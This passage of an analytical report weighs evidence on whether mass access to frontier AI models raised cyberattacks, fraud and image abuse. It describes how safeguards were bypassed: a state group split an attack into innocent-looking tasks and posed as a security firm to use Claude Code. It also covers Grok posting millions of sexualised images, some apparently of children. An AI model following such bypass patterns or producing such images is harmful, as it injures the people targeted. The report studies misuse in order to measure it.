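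Attackers also have to get into the network first. AISI said earlier in 2026 that its ranges began at initial access, so they didn't test that step. A member of the public would have to choose a worthwhile target, get into its network and avoid detection by both the target company and OpenAI. No published result shows how often ordinary users could do all this with the released GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Help for people who already know how to hack

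Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, so these testers have many of the skills of a criminal hacker. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formed 20 pairs of people with similar penetration-testing experience, then gave one person in each pair an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical test network. The agent was Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers chose this combination partly because it rarely refused authorised security work on safety grounds.

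| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Found weaknesses inside the internal network | 13 of 20 people | 3 of 20 people |
| Attacked something outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 people | 2 of 20 people |

The person with AI did better in 18 of the 20 pairs, so the uplift was large and common. AI probably helped the very best participants less, since the highest score (158) came from someone working without it.

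The researchers also let the agent attack the network alone. It scored 76, well above the average for people without AI, but never got into the internal network. Most of the people working with the same agent did get in, possibly because they often redirected it or told it where to look next. GPT-6.2 Astra needed no such help on Zero Energy, but the networks were too different for a direct comparison.

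The worst finding about misuse may be that the uplift came from a model with weak safeguards. A skilled attacker can choose a model for its weak safeguards as well as its ability, and the filters on GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2 don't stop an attacker from using a different model.

However, the study may overstate what AI adds to attackers' abilities today, because many attackers probably use it already. In a separate survey of 167 people with experience of penetration testing, 95% had used AI for it in the past year. A new model helps such people only to the extent that it is better than the one they were already using.

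### What the released version gives

Anthropic reports that Fable 5 made no progress on cybersecurity tests with its filters on, although nobody was trying to get around the filters. It also reports that in a tougher test by an outside partner, Fable 5 didn't comply with any single request for help with a cyberattack, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

These results were good at launch, but Amazon's researchers found a way around the filters within days. The tests also leave out any help real users get from the older model that answers their flagged requests, because Anthropic set the filters to block those requests entirely during testing.

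In biology, that older model for Fable 5.1 is Opus 5, according to R&D World. Opus 5 is newer than any model in the two large studies of novices, so a user with a general laboratory question could still get better advice than Active Site's participants did.

The computer study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to measuring the uplift from released models, because its participants used them with safeguards in place. Almost 90% showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards, but this doesn't show that they all got past them, since some may never have triggered a refusal. The study also predates Anthropic's much broader biology filters for Fable 5 by about a year.

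### What each study measures

| Study | People using the model | Safeguards | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory novices | No classifiers | What unrestricted models add for novices in a laboratory |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology novices | In place | What released models add for novices at a computer |
| Future of Life Institute (Anthropic's 2025 trial) | Hired participants | Removed | What an unrestricted model adds to a written plan |
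| AISI | None | Off | Unrestricted capability in cyberattacks |
| Yu and colleagues | Penetration testers | Few refusals | What a lightly restricted model adds for skilled people |
| Anthropic (Fable 5 cyber tests) | None | On | How much of the model's ability the filters let through |

None of these studies measures uplift across a product's whole user base. The participants were volunteers or paid workers, and most had either no skill in the field or a great deal of it. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users include people at every level in between.

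A simple average over all users would be of little use because almost none of them attempt serious harm. The formula for added harm uses the increase in the chance of success among those who do, with a separate figure for each type of harm. Active Site's estimate of about two extra successes per hundred people applies to students doing part of a laboratory process with materials provided, so multiplying it by the number of ChatGPT account holders would produce a large but meaningless number.

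## Whether recorded harm rose after mass releases

If wider access to stronger models has made people more dangerous, the damage should eventually appear in records of crime and cyberattacks. The most direct test so far comes from two polls of US adults that Epoch AI and Ipsos conducted in June 2026, around the launch of Claude Fable 5, and in September. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports no detectable increase between the two polls in the share of adults experiencing cyber incidents.

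Unlike most crime statistics, the polls don't rely on victims going to the police or on anyone working out that an attacker used AI. But they could only have detected a large increase.

### How big a rise the polls could have missed

Epoch AI's polls with Ipsos in March and October 2026 each had slightly over 2,000 respondents. In a sample of 2,000, an estimate of 10% has a 90% confidence interval of about 9% to 11%. A comparison between two polls is less precise because both have sampling error.

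The table gives the smallest rise that two polls of 2,000 people would detect four times out of five, at the 5% significance level. The starting shares are illustrative.

| Adults affected in June | Smallest September share the polls would reliably detect | Extra adults affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.4% | 3.9 million |
| 10% | 12.8% | 7.6 million |
| 20% | 23.7% | 9.9 million |

Several million more Americans could therefore have had a cyber incident without the polls detecting the increase. A rare kind of incident could have become more than 50% more common and also gone undetected. Weighting the answers to match the population makes the polls slightly less sensitive.

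The period a survey question covers also affects whether it can detect a rise in scam losses. In Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), 17% of 4,682 US adults had lost money to a scam at some point, including those who later got it back. The survey took place in March and April, before Fable 5 came out, so it could serve as a baseline, but repeating the same question could miss a large increase over one summer. If 1% of adults normally lose money over a summer and AI doubled that to 2%, the share who had ever lost money would be at most one percentage point higher than otherwise, which is less than the survey's 1.9-point margin of error. A question about the past three months would be far more sensitive.

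Questions about attempted scams have the opposite problem, because nearly everyone already says yes. According to AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), 92% of US adults encounter a scam attempt at least once a month. If everyone received twice as many fraudulent texts, that figure would hardly change.

Even a perfect poll would have tested only part of what people worry about, because Fable 5 was off the market from 12 June to 1 July and its filters passed most cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. A flat result could mean that those filters worked, that attackers were slow to try the model, or that they preferred another one. Epoch AI's next poll, on 9–11 October, covered how Americans use AI and feel about it, so it doesn't extend the comparison into the autumn.

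### The autumn attack reports

In late September, the security news still seemed consistent with the polls. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

The number of known software vulnerabilities had risen. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities published by notable organisations in June, over three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Part of the increase probably came from defenders using AI to search their own software. The count covers flaws that somebody has found, so a rise can mean that software is becoming safer.

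Two months later, on 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks, with incidents in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is a rise from under 7 a day to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total also includes breaches that don't. One break-in at a supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports, so the number of separate attacks may have risen less than the number of reports.

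On 5 December the FBI also warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

Some other figures are much weaker evidence. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cyber incidents nearly tripled in six months as AI tools spread* (2026) repeats an estimate, attributed to a "Rand Group", that annualised incidents rose from 3,500 to almost 10,000 after the launches of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The article links the launches to the attacks only by their timing, and much else happened in those six months, including the release of better open models and new attack software.

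The high share of attacks involving AI in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* doesn't mean that AI caused a high share of attacks. Among the people with penetration-testing experience whom Yu and colleagues surveyed, 95% had used AI for that work in the past year, and presumably most of them did this work before they used AI. If criminals are similar, AI could be involved in nearly every attack even if the number of attacks had stayed the same.

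### Why the polls and the attack reports can both be right

The simplest explanation is that Epoch AI's second poll came too early to capture much of the rise. It took place in September, when the NCSC says the rise began, and the Japanese figures and the FBI's warning concern October onwards. An attack may also come to light weeks after it happens, and people whose data an attacker stole from a company may learn of it even later, or never.

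The polls and the reports also cover different victims. Epoch AI asked individuals, while the NCSC and the FBI mostly described attacks on organisations. Suppose AI led to 5,000 additional break-ins at American companies, and 50 people at each company knew about it and would report it if polled. Those 250,000 people are about 0.1% of US adults, too few for a poll of 2,000 to detect even if the break-ins were very expensive.

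Official counts depend on what people report. AP-NORC found that only 28% of scam victims told state or local authorities and 15% told federal law enforcement. The FBI logged over 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses above $893 million, but that count omits victims who never came forward and those who couldn't tell that the voice on the phone was synthetic. Complaints will also rise without any increase in scams if publicity about AI scams persuades more victims to report them.

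The NCSC says that current tools for AI-driven attacks are "noisy", meaning that defenders can detect them easily, so these attacks may also be over-represented among those that organisations notice. The agency warns that future tools may be stealthier, in which case recorded attacks could fall while the real number rises.

AI incident statistics can include cases with no malicious user. Martin reports that in security tests in summer 2026, models built by four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) got into real systems, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Those intrusions were unrelated to how many people could use the models.

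The autumn rise still seems real. Agencies in three countries described similar trends within a few weeks of each other, and publicity alone probably couldn't produce an eightfold increase in the rate of Japanese breach reports. But the phrase "marked rise" doesn't give the size of the increase, so it is hard to judge how closely the UK's experience resembles Japan's.

### Which models the attackers used

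The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the blog post behind the November announcement, is the best evidence on how the autumn attackers got their AI. It concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out an attack as a series of steps, running tools and reacting to the results. Security professionals originally developed these frameworks to test systems with the owner's permission.

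A framework named Artex was getting the most attention in November. Attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The NCSC named five other tools and expects individual tools to fall in and out of use.

A framework needs a model to run it. According to the NCSC, the attacks became cheaper largely because these frameworks are widely available and attackers can combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers don't need an official ChatGPT or Claude account to use either.

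If most attackers use open models, the size of ChatGPT's audience explains little of the rise, and withdrawing a hosted model wouldn't stop it. That wouldn't show that wide access is harmless, because publishing a model's weights is the widest form of release.

If most attackers use resellers, their requests still go to hosted models, and the developers could in principle find them in their own traffic. The official product would then matter as the source of the accounts that resellers trade. The NCSC doesn't say how many attacks came through each route, which would be very useful to know when deciding how to respond.

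The attackers mainly gained speed and persistence. According to the agency, they are exploiting weaknesses that were already known, with tools that a typical attacker could already get. But compared with people working without them, the frameworks search more exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. Attackers can now find a forgotten key or unprotected API in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, attributed the growing threat to weaknesses that organisations had previously tolerated.

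This fits the second view of reach better than it may first appear. Organisations that were slow to fix known weaknesses were relying, perhaps unknowingly, on attackers not having time to look for them. Standard security practices could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen, but many organisations still hadn't adopted them after years of advice, and attackers changed their habits faster than defenders did.

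It also limits what the hardest laboratory tests can explain about the autumn. GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-defended simulated network, but nothing in the NCSC's description requires that much skill, and cheaper, older models could find an exposed key.

### Cases that developers disclose

Unlike pollsters and police, developers can see what people asked the model to do. In the best-known case, Anthropic described in November 2025 an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions.

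The group got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and claiming to work for a legitimate security company. Claude made mistakes, such as reporting login details that didn't work. Any paying customer could use the product, but building the system around it took a skilled team. The case is ambiguous evidence about reach, because general availability made access easier for the group, but a well-funded intelligence operation would probably have obtained accounts anyway.

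AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* lists this as one incident with 34 reports, so counting reports instead of incidents gives a very misleading total.

In October 2026, OpenAI closed accounts belonging to Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, The Record reported. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Some of the Russian campaign's claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

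The most successful parts of both campaigns relied on things a chatbot can't supply, such as an office with real employees or an editor willing to print an article. ChatGPT probably saved the operators time and money, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how much less they would have achieved without it.

A list of banned accounts is also a poor measure of trends in misuse, because the number of bans depends on both how many accounts people misuse and what share of them the company catches. Suppose criminals misuse 1,000 accounts a month. If the company improves its monitoring and catches 20% instead of 10%, bans double from 100 to 200 with no change in misuse. If half of the criminals then move to an open model, bans fall back to 100, which looks like a success even though they are still committing the same crimes.

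Companies also choose which cases to publish. A report on a foreign intelligence operation is more interesting than one on 500 people writing fake invoices, and it better displays the skill of the company's investigators. Bengio and colleagues note that much of the growing evidence of AI use in real attacks comes from AI companies' own security analyses, which outsiders can seldom check.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) takes a more systematic approach. It covers a year of attacks that Anthropic had investigated and codes them all in the same way, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The paper argues that the results challenge the usual assumption that attackers' technical sophistication, or the range of techniques they use, indicates how dangerous they are. That makes sense if a model can supply the techniques, because a beginner's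 attack may then look like an expert's. It also makes it harder to tell from developers' records who benefits from access. The analysis covers only the attackers Anthropic found.

### AI on a fraud forum

Criminals' own conversations provide evidence that doesn't depend on developers detecting misuse. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 68,000 posts and 305,000 comments, dated February 2018 to January 2026, from nine fraud-related communities on the dark web forum Dread. The researchers assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud, from obtaining hacking tools to laundering the money, and searched the text for 32 AI-related terms.

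| Stage | Main subject | AI mentions before ChatGPT | AI mentions after | Share of the stage's content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools | 14 | 668 | 1.04% |
| Acquisition | Stolen card details | 6 | 90 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods | 58 | 228 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 5 | 25 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Getting past banks' checks | 0 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Money laundering | 0 | 5 | 0.04% |

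Average monthly mentions of AI on the forum rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release, according to the paper. The increase is nearer nineteenfold, because the paper divides by 35 months when the period from December 2022 to January 2026 has 38. Some of the increase may come from growth in the forum.

The hacking community started discussing AI quickly. The community about banks first mentioned it in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the money-laundering community first mentioned it nine months later. Both communities are small, but their size doesn't fully explain the difference. At the average rate for all communities other than hacking, the bank community would have mentioned AI about 9 times and the money-laundering community about 15 times, instead of 3 and 5.

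A likely reason is that AI helps more with some parts of fraud than others. A model can write code or a convincing email, but laundering money takes bank accounts and people willing to move cash. Fraudsters therefore face delays, as companies do, and a fraud may take as long as before if the slow part is finding someone to collect the money.

AI appears in only about 1% of posts and comments even in the hacking community, so Sundriyal and colleagues' description of it as saturating the forum's knowledge-building communities seems too strong. Their comment counts suggest that AI has become an ordinary topic in the hacking community, where posts about it attract no more comments than other posts. In the communities about stolen cards, where AI is rarer, posts about it attract a median of 8 comments, compared with 4 for other posts.

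The study counts mentions rather than use. It includes posts asking whether a criminal chatbot is itself a scam, but misses a fraudster who writes every email with ChatGPT and never discusses it. Someone may also talk about a tool long before or long after using it in a crime.

Dread users mentioned ChatGPT 375 times and purpose-built criminal models, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, 109 times in total. Fraudsters there were evidently thinking more about the mass product than the specialised ones, unlike the autumn attackers the NCSC describes. The difference may reflect the type of crime, since fraudsters can use polite emails, which ordinary chatbots will write for almost anyone.

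### Sexualised images made with Grok

Harm closely followed mass access at the start of 2026, when users of the social network X asked the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok has an account on X, so anyone could reply to a picture with a request and Grok would post the altered image publicly.

The New York Times estimated that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, compared with about 300,000 in the previous nine days. It conservatively estimated that 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

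The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated a higher number. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days, and used an AI tool to identify the sexualised ones. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, which implies around 3 million such images in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 across all the images Grok produced in that period.

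Both estimates are in the millions. Sampling error hardly affects the larger one, and the range for images of children is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definitions matter much more. The CCDH included images of men and children as well as women, and didn't look at the requests behind them. Its total therefore includes pictures of invented people along with altered photographs of real ones, and doesn't measure how many people were harmed.

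In a third estimate, reported by Bloomberg, the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour from Grok over 24 hours in early January, while the five leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour. At 6,700 an hour, Grok would produce about 1.4 million images in nine days, which is reasonably close to the newspaper's figure.

Oh's comparison is the strongest evidence in this area that reach itself can cause harm. Software for making fake nude pictures had been available for years to anyone determined enough to find it. Grok gave X's huge audience a similar ability for free, without their having to look for it, and its output was about 85 times the average of the specialised sites.

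Availability was only part of the cause. X had just made it easier to edit pictures with Grok, and the surge began when Elon Musk, who owns the company, posted images made with Grok, including one of himself in a bikini. More people joined in when they saw others doing it. Image generation with Grok on X was limited to paying subscribers on 9 January, and five days later X announced further restrictions on editing pictures of real people. Most of these images would probably not have been made if the default had been different.

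### What separates the cases

Making the Grok images took one short request, and the image was itself the harm, so there were no later steps at which a person without skill, money or accomplices would fail. In the formula for added harm, the chance of success was close to 100% and the safeguards stopped very few requests, so the total harm depended almost entirely on how many people were willing to make the images. Many people evidently were willing once it seemed like a joke that everyone was making.

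Stealing data for profit is different because an attacker has to find a target, break in and turn the data into money. Evidence from Dread suggests that AI has barely come up in discussions of the last step. A loss can be recorded months after a model's release, and several other models may have come out by then.

Visibility also explains part of the contrast. Grok posted its images in public, where outsiders could count them within days. If users had made the same images in private chats, outsiders would have had no sample of 20,000 to examine, and the harm might have looked as uncertain as AI-assisted fraud does now. Some harms that seem not to have followed mass releases may just be harder to see.

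### Data that could show a link

A better victim survey would ask the same questions every month, about the past month only, and record separately whether people lost money, data or access to an account. It would also have to be much larger, because detecting a rise in victims from 2% to 2.2% of adults would take about 80,000 respondents each month. Organisations would need a separate survey.

Even a perfect survey couldn't show that a launch caused a rise in harm, because the rise may have other causes. Comparing periods or countries with and without access to a model would help. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everyone for nearly 19 days, and OpenAI sometimes releases a product in some countries before others. If attackers depended on official access to Fable 5, certain kinds of attack should have become rarer during the withdrawal and more common after it. Such a test works best when attackers'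 locations are known and few attackers can switch to another model, but both conditions are hard to meet.

Investigators could learn more by recording which model an attacker used and how they got access to it. Software left on a compromised server may show whether the attacker was running an open model or sending requests to a hosted one. Developers could then check whether a hosted request came from an ordinary account, a stolen one or a reseller. If most serious cases involve ordinary accounts, the number of people with official access matters far more than the NCSC suggests.

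Developers could also estimate how much misuse they miss. A company could have testers open 200 accounts and behave like fraudsters, without telling the staff who monitor for abuse. If the monitors caught 50 of them, or a quarter, then 1,000 bans of real accounts would suggest about 4,000 misused accounts. The estimate would be too low if real criminals hide better than the testers, but by repeating the test before and after each launch, the company could tell whether a rise in bans came from more misuse or better detection.
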